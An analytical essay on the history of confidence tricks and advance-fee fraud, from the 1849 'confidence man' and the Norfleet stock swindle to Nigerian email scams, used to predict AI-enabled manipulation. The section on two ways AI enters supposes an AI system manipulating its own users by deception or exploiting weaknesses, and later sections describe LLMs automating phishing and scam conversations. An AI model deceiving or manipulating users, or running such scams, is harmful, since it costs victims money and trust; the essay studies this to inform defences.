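# What the history of confidence fraud predicts about AI-enabled manipulation of users

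## What is a confidence fraud, and how did the classic version work?

A confidence fraud, or con, is a fraud in which the fraudster first wins the victim's trust and the victim then willingly hands over money or property. Such frauds are very old, but much of the best evidence comes from the United States between about 1850 and 1940. Professional teams there turned the con into an organised trade, and a few journalists, prosecutors, victims and scholars recorded how it worked. Their accounts are newly useful now that fraudsters use AI systems against their victims. The accounts may also help us understand the stranger possibility that an AI system manipulates its own users with no fraudster directing it.

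The name goes back to a New York arrest in July 1849. For some months a well-dressed man had been walking up to strangers, chatting with them, and asking whether they had the confidence in him to lend him their watch until the next day. According to the New-York Herald's *Arrest of the Confidence Man*, the strangers assumed he was an acquaintance they couldn't place and handed over their watches. Thomas McDonald lost a gold watch worth $110 this way on 12 May. Eight weeks later he met the man again on Liberty Street, where a policeman was nearby, and the man was arrested. Officials at the police court recognised him as William Thompson, a repeat offender.

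The legal scholars Jean Braucher and Barak Orbach went back to the record and found that Thompson was a clumsy thief, according to the abstract reprinted in Public Citizen's *Braucher & Orbach Article on Scamming*. They call him Samuel, though he used many aliases. Later writers had made him into a genius. His crude method makes him a good first example. He offered no profit and had no accomplice. He relied only on good clothes and on people's awkwardness about admitting that they did not recognise a gentleman who seemed to know them.

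McDonald and the newspaper considered it theft. Con men disagreed, according to *The Big Con* (Maurer, 1940), by David Maurer, a linguist who spent years interviewing professional criminals about their slang. They held that a con man is not a thief because the victim presses the money into his hands. Maurer says this was a point of pride, and there is some vanity in it, but the distinction matters in practice. A pickpocket relies on his victim's inattention, whereas a con man needs the victim's attention and agreement, so a better lock or a deeper pocket does nothing to stop him.

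The sociologist Erving Goffman also distinguished the con from white-collar crime. In *On Cooling the Mark Out*, Goffman (1952) wrote that the con exploits poise, while white-collar crime exploits position. A bookkeeper who embezzles already has his employer's trust, and may have deserved it for years before learning to abuse it. A con man has no such position, so he uses acting to build an informal relationship with a private person, intending from the start to abuse it. Employers can audit their bookkeepers, but there is no such check on a stranger who befriends someone in a hotel lobby.

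Thompson took only what people had on them, which makes his fraud a short con. American swindlers worked on that scale for most of the nineteenth century. That began to change around 1870 in Cheyenne, Wyoming, when a card sharp named Ben Marks, tired of competing on the street, opened a shop with attractive goods in the window, all priced at a dollar. The goods never left the shop. Inside, shills (accomplices who pose as independent customers or witnesses) kept several card games going. Maurer traces the big store to this shop. A big store is a fake business, such as a betting shop or broker's office, staffed by accomplices to make the fraud look real.

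Buck Boatwright, who staged fixed prizefights in Missouri and Kansas around 1900, was among those who improved on the idea. He slipped the mark (the intended victim) a few hundred dollars to start betting with, which made him more willing to go home for more money. Boatwright also kept the stakes in a safe with a second door at the back, so an assistant in the next room could take the banknotes out and hand them to another shill to bet again. CrimeReads' *The evolution and art of the big con* dates the mature big con to 1900–1920, by which time the fraud ran for days or weeks and brought in five- and six-figure sums.

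### The rag, step by step

Maurer described three big cons. The wire used race results that a telegraph clerk supposedly delayed, the pay-off used supposedly fixed races, and the rag used supposedly rigged stocks. The rag is the easiest to follow from several sides because one of its marks, J. Frank Norfleet, wrote a memoir, *Norfleet* (1924). Norfleet was a fifty-four-year-old Texas rancher who came to Dallas in November 1919 to sell land. He met a gang of five led by Joseph Furey, whose routine was by then close to perfect, according to Fortune's *Meet Bernie Madoff's ancestors* (2012). By the last round he had lost $45,000, which Texas Co-op Power puts at nearly $750,000 today. In *The Mark Inside* (2012), the historian Amy Reading retells the case as a play in nine acts that follow Maurer's steps.

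The fraud began with Reno Hamlin, the roper, whose job was to find the mark, make contact and win his initial trust. Hamlin worked the railway station and the hotels, listening to conversations and reading registers across the counter. By Reading's account, he wanted a self-made man from a smaller town, travelling alone on business, who could raise $20,000 to $50,000 within a day or two but was not so rich that he would refer the deal to his accountants. This search left the mark's judgement unaffected but selected a man who was away from the people who might correct it. Norfleet had no local banker to ask in Dallas. He lacked an independent channel, meaning a way to check a claim without relying on anything supplied or controlled by the person making it.

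The swindlers then worked to win Norfleet's trust. Hamlin, dressed like a countryman, praised a carload of mules he had seen, which turned out to be Norfleet's own. He agreed to buy a shipment, then signalled to a second roper, W. B. Spencer, who walked in posing as a land buyer for a Minneapolis company. Spencer seemed reluctant at first, saying he was busy with another property and did not want to raise Norfleet's hopes. The next day he was keen, and invited Norfleet to share his hotel room. His initial reluctance made the offer look like luck rather than a sales pitch, and sharing a room meant that Norfleet seldom had time alone to think. Hamlin's part ended after two days, and nobody mentioned the mule deal again.

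The roper then hands the victim to the inside man, the senior member of the team, who closes the fraud. In the lobby of the Adolphus Hotel, Norfleet felt a wallet that Spencer had just pushed into his chair. It held $240, a Masonic card, a $100,000 bond, a cipher card and papers in the name of J. B. Stetson. Spencer asked what they should do, and in *Norfleet* the rancher recalls proposing that they find the owner. "Stetson" was Furey, the inside man. He opened his door a crack, said he had lost nothing, shut it, and then came running after them. Norfleet now believed that he had found this man himself, through his own honesty. He sensibly made Furey describe the wallet in detail before returning it, but the gang had supplied both the wallet and the description.

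Furey then told the tale, the story of how the money would come. He apologised for his rudeness and said he had feared reporters. He said he worked for a secret Wall Street syndicate that could move the market, and that he traded on coded telegrams giving the direction of each move in advance. He then hurried off to the exchange, leaving the two men with a pile of confusing documents. Spencer handed these to Norfleet one after another and kept murmuring how fortunate they were to have met such a big man. The story gave Norfleet an innocent reason for the secrecy, and Spencer seemed to be reaching the same conclusions as him at the same pace.

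Norfleet had refused a $100 reward, so Furey offered to invest the $100 for him, went out, and came back with $800. This was the convincer, a small early win that persuades the mark to risk much more. It gave Norfleet cash when all he'd had before was a stranger's word. "No mark has ever been able to resist" it, Reading writes in West Hawaii Today's *When swindlers worked the Big Con on stock investors* (2013), though she offers that as a truism of the trade, not a finding.

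Even so, *Norfleet* recounts that he tried to back out the next day. Furey took him through the exchange, where a man asked whether Norfleet was a member and showed him out. Norfleet announced that he would drop the whole thing. Spencer immediately offered to place all the orders himself, so that Norfleet would take part only "in a financial way", and Norfleet agreed. Spencer had removed the part of the plan that bothered Norfleet instead of arguing with him. In a passage preserved in biblio-excerptise's *The American Confidence Man*, Maurer wrote that the inside man had to be "a playwright extempore". On this evidence, a good roper needed the same skill.

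Over the next few days the paper profits rose to $28,000. Then another accomplice, posing as the secretary of the exchange, burst in and said he would have to seize the winnings because Norfleet was not a member and the trades were illegal. Furey asked whether Norfleet could keep the winnings by putting down the cash deposit that members owed, and the "secretary" agreed. Furey and Spencer gently found out how much Norfleet could raise, a step con men called the breakdown, and he named $20,000. He was now deciding whether to let $28,000 of his own go, rather than whether to gamble $20,000 on a stranger's scheme.

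The gang sent Norfleet home for the money. This was risky for them, because his wife or banker might ask questions, and Spencer went with him. Spencer ate Eliza Norfleet's baked ham while her husband visited the bank.

The fullest account of how the money was taken comes from Denver, where Len Reamey, an insider, described a fake exchange to the district attorney, Philip Van Cise. *Anatomy Of A Con* explains how it worked. The exchange was a few connected rooms with a dead telephone, a folding oilcloth blackboard, and some shills walking in and out. The mark brought his cash there to prove that he could have covered an earlier trade. While he went out for a cold drink, the staff replaced the cash with bundles of paper wrapped in real notes. The roper then pretended to make a mistake, buying a stock he had orders to sell, and the price on the blackboard dropped ten points. The inside man attacked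 the roper, and the clerk threatened to call the police. The mark believed that the roper's stupidity had lost everybody's money, so he was angry at the roper, who seemed to have lost as much as he had.

Fraudsters had several ways to get away from the mark, a stage called the blow-off. The Denver mark took a train to San Francisco to win his money back and found a telegram directing him to Chicago, then another to New York, then one telling him to go home and wait. *The Big Con*, adiamond.me's summary of Maurer, relates that in the wire the inside man sometimes pretended to shoot the roper, using blanks and chicken blood, so that the mark fled believing he was an accessory to murder. Furey just failed to turn up at a hotel one morning. Most gangs also tried to console the mark so that he would not complain ("cooling out") and bribed officials for protection ("the fix"). The consolation failed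 with Norfleet, who chased the five men for 30,000 miles.

Some details of this account may be unreliable, because Maurer's informants were con men with every reason to make the trade look brilliant. Maurer admits to changing names and circumstances, and he asked in his will for his archive to be destroyed, so nobody can check his notes. The outline still looks solid, because Maurer's criminals, a victim in Texas and an insider in Denver describe much the same sequence. According to CrimeReads, Van Cise had also concluded by 1920 that the stock cons he broke up all followed one script.

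The psychological explanation has weaker support. Konnikova (2016) argues in *The Confidence Game* that rapport has to come before logic, and that late in a con the victims are so invested that they do most of the persuading themselves. The second claim fits Norfleet's trip to the bank better than his attempt to quit, when Spencer had to persuade him. Both claims are interpretations of cons that succeeded, and the men who finished their drink and walked away from Hamlin left no memoirs to compare them with.

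### Smith's six stages

Before Maurer, Edward H. Smith's *Confessions of a Confidence Man* (1923) divided the con into six stages, and meddic.jp's *con game* reproduces his wording. Smith acknowledged that some games leave out a stage, though he thought such a game "not a model one". His list matches Maurer's in the middle but differs at the beginning and end.

| Smith's stage | Nearest of Maurer's steps | An instance |
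|---|---|---|
| Foundation work (planning, hiring assistants) | Putting the mark up | Hamlin reads hotel registers |
| Approach | Playing the con; roping the mark | The mules, then the wallet |
| Build-up | Telling the tale | The coded telegrams |
| Pay-off, or convincer | The convincer | $100 becomes $800 |
| The hurrah (a sudden crisis) | No separate step | The "secretary" threatens to seize the winnings |
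| The in-and-in (the con man adds his own money) | No separate step | The Denver roper puts up $20,000 beside the mark |
| No separate stage | Breakdown, send, touch, blow-off, fix | Norfleet fetches $20,000; Furey vanishes |

Smith was chiefly interested in how a person comes to agree. He gives the manufactured crisis its own name, and he sees that a con man who puts in money alongside the mark removes a doubt and also gains some control over what happens next. He adds "corroboration" for games against bankers and other shrewd people. Maurer was describing a business, and half of his ten steps deal with sizing up the money, moving it, taking it and avoiding the consequences. He separates winning trust from handing that trust over because different men did the two jobs in the gangs he described.

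Smith's stages could in principle all take place in one conversation with one speaker, while Maurer's need an organisation, with someone to collect the money and somewhere to run. It is therefore reasonable to guess that Smith's list better predicts manipulation by a chatbot, and Maurer's better predicts fraud by a criminal group that uses one.

### What belongs to the structure and what to the period

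Maurer held that the steps vary widely in detail from game to game while the principles stay the same. His own material allows a rough test of this, because the games he describes were set at various times around prizefights, horse races and the stock exchange. Seven features survived every change of setting, which suggests that they are part of the fraud's basic structure.

1. The fraudsters stage the trust. They build a relationship before their main request for money, and for the sake of that request.
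2. They divide the labour, so that the person who asks for the money is not the one who first made friends.
3. They fabricate a setting, and the mark's own checks then run on materials they control.
4. They supply false witnesses, who seem to have no stake or to share the mark's own.
5. They let the mark win something small and early.
6. They give him a reason to keep the matter secret from anyone who might advise him.
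7. They press him for time, usually at the moment when he might notice an error.

Con men created time pressure deliberately. In Denver, the inside man wrote the wrong initials on an order just before the market "closed", and the mark who let the mistake pass became partly responsible for the trouble it caused later. Betting stores used the "shut-out", which The New York Review of Books defines as keeping the mark from placing his first bet so that he grows more eager and more reckless. Braucher and Orbach count using time to trap people into mistakes among the core elements of scamming.

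Not every con has all seven features. Thompson used little besides staged trust. Two swindlers without a store could play the rag "against the wall", without showing the mark a trading room, though CrimeReads calls that version much trickier. Only the staged trust and the willing handover define the crime. The other six features mostly increase how much money a con can bring in and how many people it works on.

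The hotel lobbies, telegrams, cipher cards and bundles of banknotes were specific to the period. So, probably, was the choice of a prosperous man travelling alone as the mark, which reflected who controlled money in 1919 and could sign for it without asking anyone. It is harder to tell whether the crooked scheme was also specific to the period. Maurer thought the con man prospered only through his victim's dishonesty, and Goffman agreed that the American con depended on a willingness to bend the law. But Thompson's victims had done nothing dishonest and were only being polite. A shady deal reliably provides secrecy, but a fraudster can get that in other ways.

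Evidence from outside the big con gives this division some support. *Fraud Lexica* (2017) traces swindlers' slang from early nineteenth-century auctioneers through Gilded Age stockbrokers to the operators of online auction sites, as it adapted to each new technology. The shared slang suggests that people in the trade kept recognising their own work in new settings, though it is weaker evidence than shared steps would be, since words can outlast the practices they once named.

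### Two ways AI enters

AI can enter this picture at two different points, and the history bears on them with unequal force.

In one case, a person who intends to take somebody's money uses AI as a tool for part of the work. The tool might be a large language model (LLM), the kind of system, trained on text, that chatbots and AI agents are built on. This case includes a swindler who has a chatbot write his love letters, and also one whose software invents a lie he never thought of, because the money still goes to him. Every element of the old definition is present, and the historical record applies about as directly as it applied to the telephone.

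In the other case the manipulation comes from the model itself. Someone uses an AI system for advice, company or help with a task, and the system influences them by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses rather than by giving them good reasons. The user may lose money, make a bad decision or let a friendship lapse. No criminal chose this user, and it may be that nobody intends the harm, although fraud normally requires intent. A simple test for doubtful examples is whether the harmful influence would stop if nobody wanted the victim to lose. If it would, the AI was an instrument.

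For this second case, the history offers an analogy, not a precedent. Goffman comes closest to a precedent when he extends the word "mark" to people whose expectations collapse "even though the operators acted in good faith". But he was writing about the consolation such people need afterwards, not how they came to believe. His contrast between poise and position may be more useful. A chatbot works by poise to the extent that it is charming, but people also trust it because a known company offers it as an assistant. This gives it a kind of position, which Furey never had.

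## What happened to fraud when earlier technologies made contact cheaper?

Furey's gang had to spend days with Norfleet to take his $45,000. Other swindlers worked by post, and enough of their letters survive to follow one fraud, the Spanish Prisoner, as it became cheaper to reach strangers. In this fraud, a man in a foreign prison writes to a stranger and promises a share of a hidden fortune if the recipient first sends a little money to release it. It is an early form of advance-fee fraud, in which the victim pays up front for a larger sum that never arrives.

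In his memoirs, Eugène-François Vidocq described a letter fraud run by prison inmates. He was a French convict and serial escaper who later ran a police brigade of thief-catchers in Paris, as the London Review of Books' *Memoirs of Vidocq* recounts. The inmates learned the addresses of rich people in the provinces from newly arrived prisoners. They then wrote to those people, posing as a nobleman's valet who had thrown a casket of gold and diamonds into a ditch while fleeing from soldiers. The inmates had plenty of time, but they needed a supply of names from outside.

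### Luis Ramos and his chaplain

*Proto-Spam* (The Appendix, 2013), by the historian Robert Whitaker, gives much fuller examples from British police and Foreign Office files. In 1905 Paul Webb, a shopkeeper in Sloane Street, London, received a letter in pleasant cursive from "Luis Ramos". Ramos wrote that he had been private secretary to a Spanish general in Cuba, had joined the rebels, and had escaped to England with £37,000. He said that after his wife died he had put the money in an English bank and gone home to fetch his daughter Mary, but the authorities had seized him as he landed. He claimed to be dying in a Barcelona prison, with the bank receipt in a secret drawer in his confiscated luggage, and begged Webb to send money to free the girl and the luggage.

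Webb telegraphed the prison chaplain, "Jean Richard", whom Ramos had named as his go-between. In further letters, Ramos appointed Webb as Mary's guardian, and Richard confirmed the story in different handwriting, on what looked like church stationery. After nearly a month's silence, Richard wrote that Ramos had died of hepatitis, and enclosed a will, a death certificate and a Spanish newspaper notice of the death. Nobody had named a sum until this last letter, which put it at £59. Webb went to the police.

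These letters contain six of the seven features that recur in the American big cons. Ramos built the relationship and pleaded for funds in general terms. He left the chaplain, Richard, to name the sum, so a letter in a second handwriting did the inside man's job of closing the deal. Richard also served as a false witness. Webb's one attempt to check the story went to an address the swindlers had given him, and forged papers supported the story. Ramos's illness made the matter urgent. He also warned Webb that telling the authorities would put the girl at risk, which shows that a fraudster could use a victim's kindness, as well as a crooked deal, to keep him quiet. Only the convincer, a small payout to the victim, is missing, probably because Ramos would have had to send real money to people he could not watch.

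The letters were skilfully written, but they were also, in a sense, mass-produced. Webb's second letter opened with the name of a Thomas McGill, and four days later the same letter arrived again with Webb's name on it. Another went to a William Topley who had been dead for more than twenty years. In 1908 a Harry Robertson reported his fourth prisoner letter, which opened "Dear Robertson Harry" and claimed kinship through a Mrs Mary Harry. The writer was copying from a model letter and losing track of the names. Even so, Margaret McAllister of Stirlingshire sent Richard a cheque for £60.

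### Vincente Olivier and *Who's Who*

In the 1930s and 1940s, "Vincente Olivier" of Mexico City sent dozens of letters to British executives, officers, ministers and politicians. His letters still featured the prison, the child and the intermediary, but he typed them, which let him send more, and he only occasionally included a detailed story or forged documents. Whitaker thinks he shared the modern spammer's preference for quantity over quality.

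Olivier also had better data. From 1897 the directory *Who's Who* printed short biographies of prominent people with their official addresses and club memberships, so he could look up prosperous, living people and find their correct addresses in one book. Whitaker guesses that Ramos had searched death notices for families with ties to Britain, which was slow and may explain why he kept mentioning dead relatives.

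Olivier seems to have used the directory to choose people and hardly at all to tailor what he wrote to them. His letters began by saying that he had been sent by someone "who knows you and who has highly spoken about you", which could apply to anyone. Ramos's personal touches took labour, and each one gave him another chance to get something wrong. Olivier put his effort into the list and kept the letter general, an approach that the typewriter and the directory together made sensible. Neither man could send letters in bulk and also fit each one closely to its reader.

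Whitaker does not report how much either swindler made, so nobody can say which method was more profitable. The typewriter was also only one difference between them. They worked decades apart, from different countries and against the backdrop of different wars.

### From counterfeit stamps to email

Nigerian fraudsters took up the advance-fee letter in the 1980s, after the country's oil bubble burst. Finn Brunton explains in *A Brief History of the Internet's Favorite Scam* that the scam reached an enormous volume before email played much part in it. The fraudsters made contact cheap by counterfeiting the postage. When American postal officials cracked down in 1998, they seized 2.3 million letters at New York's JFK Airport in three months, or about 25,000 a day.

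Email removed the need for stamps. Young men in internet cafés, paying 70 cents an hour, worked from templates that they shared by email and on thumb drives, changing the names and adding whatever was in the news. The props also changed, from the death certificate Webb got to faxes on United Nations letterhead, photographs of gold bars, and telephone numbers that someone answered. In *Fraud Lexicons* (2017), a study of swindlers' slang, the historian Edward Balleisen finds the same psychological method in the "Spanish letter" of the 1940s and the "Nigerian email". In both, the swindler gets the reader's interest, creates a bond with a likeable person in trouble, asks for help in return for a large reward, and then requires the reader to make a payment before receiving it.

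The café writers rarely took the money themselves. According to Brunton, they looked for people who would answer and passed them up to a smaller group of bosses, some of them lawyers, accountants and engineers. The bosses had stolen or forged stationery from embassies and central banks, and could pay to stage meetings abroad. This is the old split between roper and inside man, except that the roper's work had become so cheap that it paid badly, and one writer called himself "just a struggle-man". The largest sums needed the expensive part of the operation. A template from an internet café would not have been enough to get the $242 million that a banker named Nelson Sakaguchi transferred out of Brazil's Banco Noroeste between 1995 and 1997 for a supposed airport contract.

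The green-goods swindle, a New York fraud of the 1890s, followed a similar pattern. A gang mailed circulars offering perfect counterfeit banknotes at a fraction of their face value. *The Literature of Fraud and Swindling* (Patterson Smith, 1997) describes a state inquiry that obtained a printer's bill for 100,000 sets of these circulars, each with a fake newspaper article. The mailing was cheap and anonymous, but the buyer then had to come in person with cash. One man steered him to the meeting, two more swapped the packages, and a fourth followed him afterwards, ready to pose as a detective if he made trouble. The gangs also bribed the police, telegraph workers who handled the replies, and postal workers who dealt with thousands of undeliverable envelopes. Cheap printing did not reduce the cost of these bribes or of the men needed to complete each sale.

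### The sucker list

From *Who's Who* a swindler could learn who was rich, but not who would pay. Fraudsters solved that by keeping records.

The earliest lists held only prospects. In about 1854 a fifteen-year-old New York law clerk called George used a national directory to pick out rural lawyers who did no business with his firm. Chief Marketer's *The Oldest Scam* retells the case from a postal inspector's account. George wrote to each lawyer that a package had come from Liverpool with six shillings due. Some paid, perhaps hoping for an inheritance. Inspectors caught him by comparing his mailing list with the ticks in the office directory.

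Six shillings was too little for most people to make a fuss about. The showman P. T. Barnum noticed the same thing about crooked lottery sellers, whose circulars he collected in the winter of 1864–65. Most of them wanted $10, and he thought no single victim lost enough to pursue the matter. In the chapter that Standard Ebooks reproduces, he sets four of the circulars side by side and points out that four supposedly separate firms used the same lithographed handwriting, which made a printed sheet look like a personal letter. The victims couldn't make that comparison, because each would have seen only one circular.

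The true sucker list, which records people who have already fallen for a fraud or look likely to, came later. The abstract of Balleisen's 2018 article on its history, included in Mack's *Cons and Scams* (2018), places its origin in the late nineteenth century, when American businesses were learning to sell to a national market. Lawful sellers wanted lists too, and the Saturday Evening Post's *The “Junk Mail” Men* (2019) describes how publishers and jewellers found that a list of their customers could be a source of pure profit. Balleisen's *Private Cops on the Fraud Beat* (2009) shows that stock swindlers of the 1910s and 1920s bought lists of past victims from specialist brokers. The swindlers used these lists to send newsletters to tens or even hundreds of thousands of people, and ran "boiler rooms" of salesmen who pitched shares by telephone.

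Cheap long-distance calls made the lists even more useful. Balleisen (2017), in *Avenues for Further Inquiry*, counts them, and later the internet, as important new platforms for consumer fraud, and refers to an explosion of telemarketing fraud in the 1980s. By then a list might include how much each person had spent, according to Crimes of Persuasion, a website about telephone fraud. A glossary that Balleisen reprints calls this kind of list a "reload list". The glossary also describes three people in Arizona who used sixteen company names, bought lists from fraudulent telemarketers, and called the victims offering to recover their money for a fee.

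So a payment gave the fraudster both money and information he could sell. The information saved the next fraudster from talking to people who would never pay. After one loss, a victim was therefore more likely to suffer another, although people expect victims to learn from a loss.

### Innovation and lawful business

In *The Enduring Dilemmas of Antifraud Regulation*, Balleisen writes that "openness to innovation has always meant openness to creative deception". He attributes this, in a 2017 newspaper essay, *Suckering Americans is a hot growth industry*, to new products and new ways of doing business, which widen the gap between what sellers and buyers know just when buyers are most enthusiastic. To explain why old tricks keep working in new settings, he quotes Edward H. Smith, who divided the con into six stages. Smith thought a new trick was usually "a disguised evolution of an older swindle",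 but the victim had not seen it before.

I find the mechanism persuasive as far as it goes, but technology was never the only thing changing.

Balleisen blames much of the growth in American fraud since 1980 on deregulation and cuts to enforcement budgets. Amy Reading told WUWM (2015) that slow communication let travelling con men repeat the same trick from town to town, so faster communication can spread warnings as well as fraud.

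Balleisen's subject is also fraud by businesses. He explicitly leaves aside most classic cons and advance-fee scams, so applying his argument to them is an inference. His evidence applies more directly to lawful firms, which he says competition often pushed into misrepresentation. American fraud slang mostly described individual tricksters until the early twentieth century, then increasingly described companies. One later term, "bushing", describes a car salesman offering a very high trade-in price that he knows his manager will refuse. The offer stops the customer from looking elsewhere while the salesman talks the price down. It resembles a convincer, though the customer may still get a car.

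### How far to trust the record

Much of this history comes from people who had reasons to embellish it. In the preface to *Mémoires de Vidocq, chef de la police de Sureté jusqu'en 1827*, Vidocq admits that he let a hired reviser rework his text. Claims about the fraud's age are even less reliable. Denver Public Library dates it to the late 1600s, while Kathryn Auger, in *Only the Technology Has Changed*, dates it to the time of Sir Francis Drake, a century earlier. Whitaker traces it in Britain to the Peninsular War, and about two hundred years is the safer estimate.

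The American sources are not fully independent of one another. Patterson Smith notes that the first academic study of swindlers, Edwin Sutherland's *The Professional Thief* (1937), drew on the Denver prosecutor Van Cise, the Texas victim Norfleet, and a swindler's 1909 confession that Ricky Jay, an authority on confidence games, did not entirely trust. Norfleet wrote his memoir to recoup his losses, and a second writer reworked it in 1927. His account agrees with Van Cise's, but the two are less independent than they look because Norfleet had served as a decoy for Van Cise in Denver. The other main witnesses, Maurer's informants, made their living by lying to people.

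Police files have a different fault, because they contain only what people reported. Whitaker writes that Ramos's letters found willing victims as often as they missed, but no police file could establish that. The files omit people who threw the letter away and people who paid but kept quiet. Green-goods buyers rarely complained because they feared prosecution themselves, according to the U.S. Postal Inspection Service's *The Ages of Fraud Part 1*. Balleisen (2018) adds in *A Brief Consideration of Primary Sources and Methods* that many victims never realised they had been defrauded.

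The Spanish Prisoner is famous because it lasted, so relying on it could also exaggerate how long frauds survive. Other frauds faded, including the green-goods swindle. In the 1990s a dealer showed Patterson Smith one of its circulars because the dealer could not identify it. However, the swindle's mass mailing and forged news clipping did reappear elsewhere.

Evidence like this can show that a technique worked on somebody and that swindlers returned to it when the medium changed. It cannot give a success rate, because nobody counted the unanswered letters. It also cannot isolate the effect of a technology. Whitaker attributes the British surge after 1900 to both better international post and the Spanish-American War, and the Nigerian letters followed an economic collapse. The history can therefore support predictions about the form of a fraud and which parts of it will still take substantial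 time or money, but not about how much money people will lose.

Unlike the earlier media, an LLM can also keep up the conversation. The post, the telephone and email made it cheaper to send a message or place a call, but a person still had to write or speak the replies.

### Five predictions

The following predictions about AI are inferences from the history of fraud. None of the historians made them, and each could be wrong.

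1. The stages of the con will persist under new props. Fraudsters who use AI will still build trust before their main request for money, supply false witnesses and hurry the victim. This has the best historical support, since the same sequence appears in hotel lobbies, handwritten letters and email. A large class of successful cons that skipped the staged trust would count against it.

2. Cheaper contact will reach people who were once not worth the effort. Hamlin looked for a man who could raise at least $20,000, while the lottery sellers could profit from $10 because they never had to meet anyone. If conversation becomes cheap too, people with modest savings should start to receive the patient personal attention that Norfleet got. The prediction fails if fraudsters use AI only to pursue the same victims as before.

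3. The bottleneck will move to extracting the money and moving it. Green-goods gangs still needed men in a room, and the Nigerian bosses still needed forged stationery and staged meetings. Fraud should therefore grow more slowly than the number of messages, and people who can collect and launder payments should take a larger share. Cheap, automated ways of moving stolen money would remove this limit.

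4. Lawful firms under competition will adopt milder forms of the same techniques. Balleisen documents this for ordinary commerce. Extending it to companies that sell AI systems takes a further step, because their products can hold the conversation themselves. It would be wrong if firms competing for users' time and money consistently gave up profitable forms of flattery or pressure without outside compulsion.

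5. Defences that check claims or block payments will outlast those that depend on spotting a fake. Ramos gave himself away by writing to the dead, and Olivier's directory largely cured that fault. By contrast, when the Spanish ambassador gave London police a list of likely targets, they reached a cycle dealer named Charles Clark after he had answered his first letter but before he had sent any money. The check has to use an independent channel, since Webb's telegram went straight to the false chaplain. Of the five, this prediction rests on the fewest cases, and it would fail if people kept recognising AI-made fakes reliably as the fakes improved.

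## Why do fraudsters filter their victims, and what does cheap AI labour change?

The café writers in Nigeria could send a template to thousands of strangers for almost nothing, but somebody then had to answer everyone who wrote back. Most of those people would never pay. They got bored, asked a relative, or went along with the story until the first request for money. Someone who answers the first message but never pays is a false positive, and dealing with them takes effort. A fraudster who attracts enough false positives will lose money even if his story is good.

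*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, by the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley (2012), proposes that scammers save work by opening with an absurd story. Anyone who recognises the story deletes the email and takes up none of the fraudster's time, while the few who reply are unusually likely to pay. This could explain why scammers kept mentioning Nigeria even though, by 2011, Google was completing a search for "Nigeria" with "Nigerian scam". On a website that catalogued scam emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named some other West African country. The writers invented stolen millions and wicked in-laws, so they could surely have invented a different location too.

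### The cost of a wrong guess

Suppose that a share *d* of the people a fraudster contacts are viable, meaning that they will pay if he puts in the work. Each viable person he pursues brings a net gain *G*, and each non-viable person he pursues costs him *C*, mostly in time. The true positive rate *t* is the share of viable people he pursues. The false positive rate *f* is the share of non-viable people he pursues. His expected profit per person contacted is then:

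*d·t·G − (1 − d)·f·C*

He would like a high *t* and a low *f*, but a message that attracts more of the viable people also attracts more of the others. Herley imagines the fraudster ranking people by how likely they seem to pay and working down the list. The best prospects come first, so *t* climbs quickly at the start and then more and more slowly as *f* rises. The fraudster should stop when the next few people would cost as much as they bring in, which happens when the rise in *t* for each unit rise in *f* has fallen to:

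*((1 − d) / d) × (C / G)*

The fraudster should stop sooner when this number is larger, which happens when victims are rare, conversations are costly or takings are small. He can profitably pursue everyone only if *d* is greater than *C / (G + C)*. If 1% of people are viable, for instance, a success has to bring in more than 99 times what a failure costs.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A fraudster contacts 1,000,000 people, of whom 100 are viable, and gains $2,000 from each person who pays. A plausible message draws in 90% of the viable people and 1% of the rest. An implausible message draws in 50% of the viable people and 0.01% of the rest.

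| | Plausible message | Implausible message |
|---|---|---|
| Victims who pay | 90 | 50 |
| False positives | about 10,000 | about 100 |
| Profit if each false positive costs $20 | about −$20,000 | about $98,000 |
| Profit if each false positive costs $0.20 | about $178,000 | about $100,000 |

The plausible message brings in 40 more victims, but also about 9,900 more false positives, people who waste the fraudster's time. That is nearly 250 for each extra victim. If each false positive costs him $20, he spends almost $5,000 to gain $2,000 from each extra victim. If each costs 20 cents, he spends about $50 for the same gain, so the plausible message becomes the more profitable one. The two messages are equally profitable when a false positive costs about $8.

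The same arithmetic supports the earlier prediction that fraudsters will reach people with modest savings once conversation is cheap. With the plausible message, a fraudster must take about $2,200 from each victim to break even at the higher cost, but only about $22 at the lower cost.

The drop from $20 to 20 cents also implies that many more people will have to deal with fraudsters, including people who never lose anything, because it lowers the stopping value from about 100 to about 1. In Herley's example, a fraudster can tell a viable person from a non-viable one nine times out of ten. At a stopping value of 100, he pursues about 5% of viable people and 0.03% of the others. At a value of 1, he pursues 82% and 18%. Out of a million people, his fruitless conversations would rise from about 300 to about 180,000.

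Cheaper conversations also reduce the fraudster's financial risk. Herley describes a fraudster with $10,000 who spends $20 on each attempt and succeeds, on average, once in a thousand attempts. He has about a 60% chance of running out of money before he finds his first victim. At 20 cents an attempt, the same budget would buy 50,000 attempts and yield about 50 victims on average.

### How realistic are the two costs?

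Both costs are close to figures from phishing research. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), researchers took about 34 minutes to look up a target and write one personalised email by hand, which costs about $20 at the average American wage they used. An LLM did the same job for about four cents. A false positive who gives up after a handful of messages might therefore cost an automated operation about 20 cents.

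But the researchers also used an average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour, and at that rate 34 minutes costs about $3. That is well below the $8 at which the plausible message becomes the better choice. A gang with cheap enough human labour, such as the coerced workers in scam compounds, would have had reason to loosen its filter before LLMs existed.

Herley deduced his explanation of the Nigerian emails from the economics of fraud, and he had no testimony from fraudsters to test it against. The café writers shared templates, so "Nigeria" may have survived partly because people kept copying it. Both explanations could be true, since a template that attracted too many time-wasters would have earned less, and fewer people would have copied it. The filtering would then have come from trial and error, and nobody would have needed to plan it.

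Herley also calls the people who remain "gullible", which is doubtful. According to flyingpenguin's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Ottenheimer, a researcher who studied the language of the emails, said the victims were mainly well-educated Westerners such as professors, doctors and bankers. Herley's model works without gullibility as long as the message separates people who will eventually pay from people who won't, and a surgeon who has never heard of the scam could easily be among those who pay.

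### The argument that LLMs remove the filter

The security researchers Schneier and Raghavan (2023) applied this reasoning to LLMs in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, a few months after ChatGPT's release. They thought experiments on whether ChatGPT could write a good phishing email missed the real risk. In their view, fraudsters already had enough replies but were limited by the slow work of persuading those people to send money, which an LLM could do in hundreds or thousands of conversations at once. Even the models' tendency to confidently make things up would help, because a fraudster has to improvise in response to whatever the other person says.

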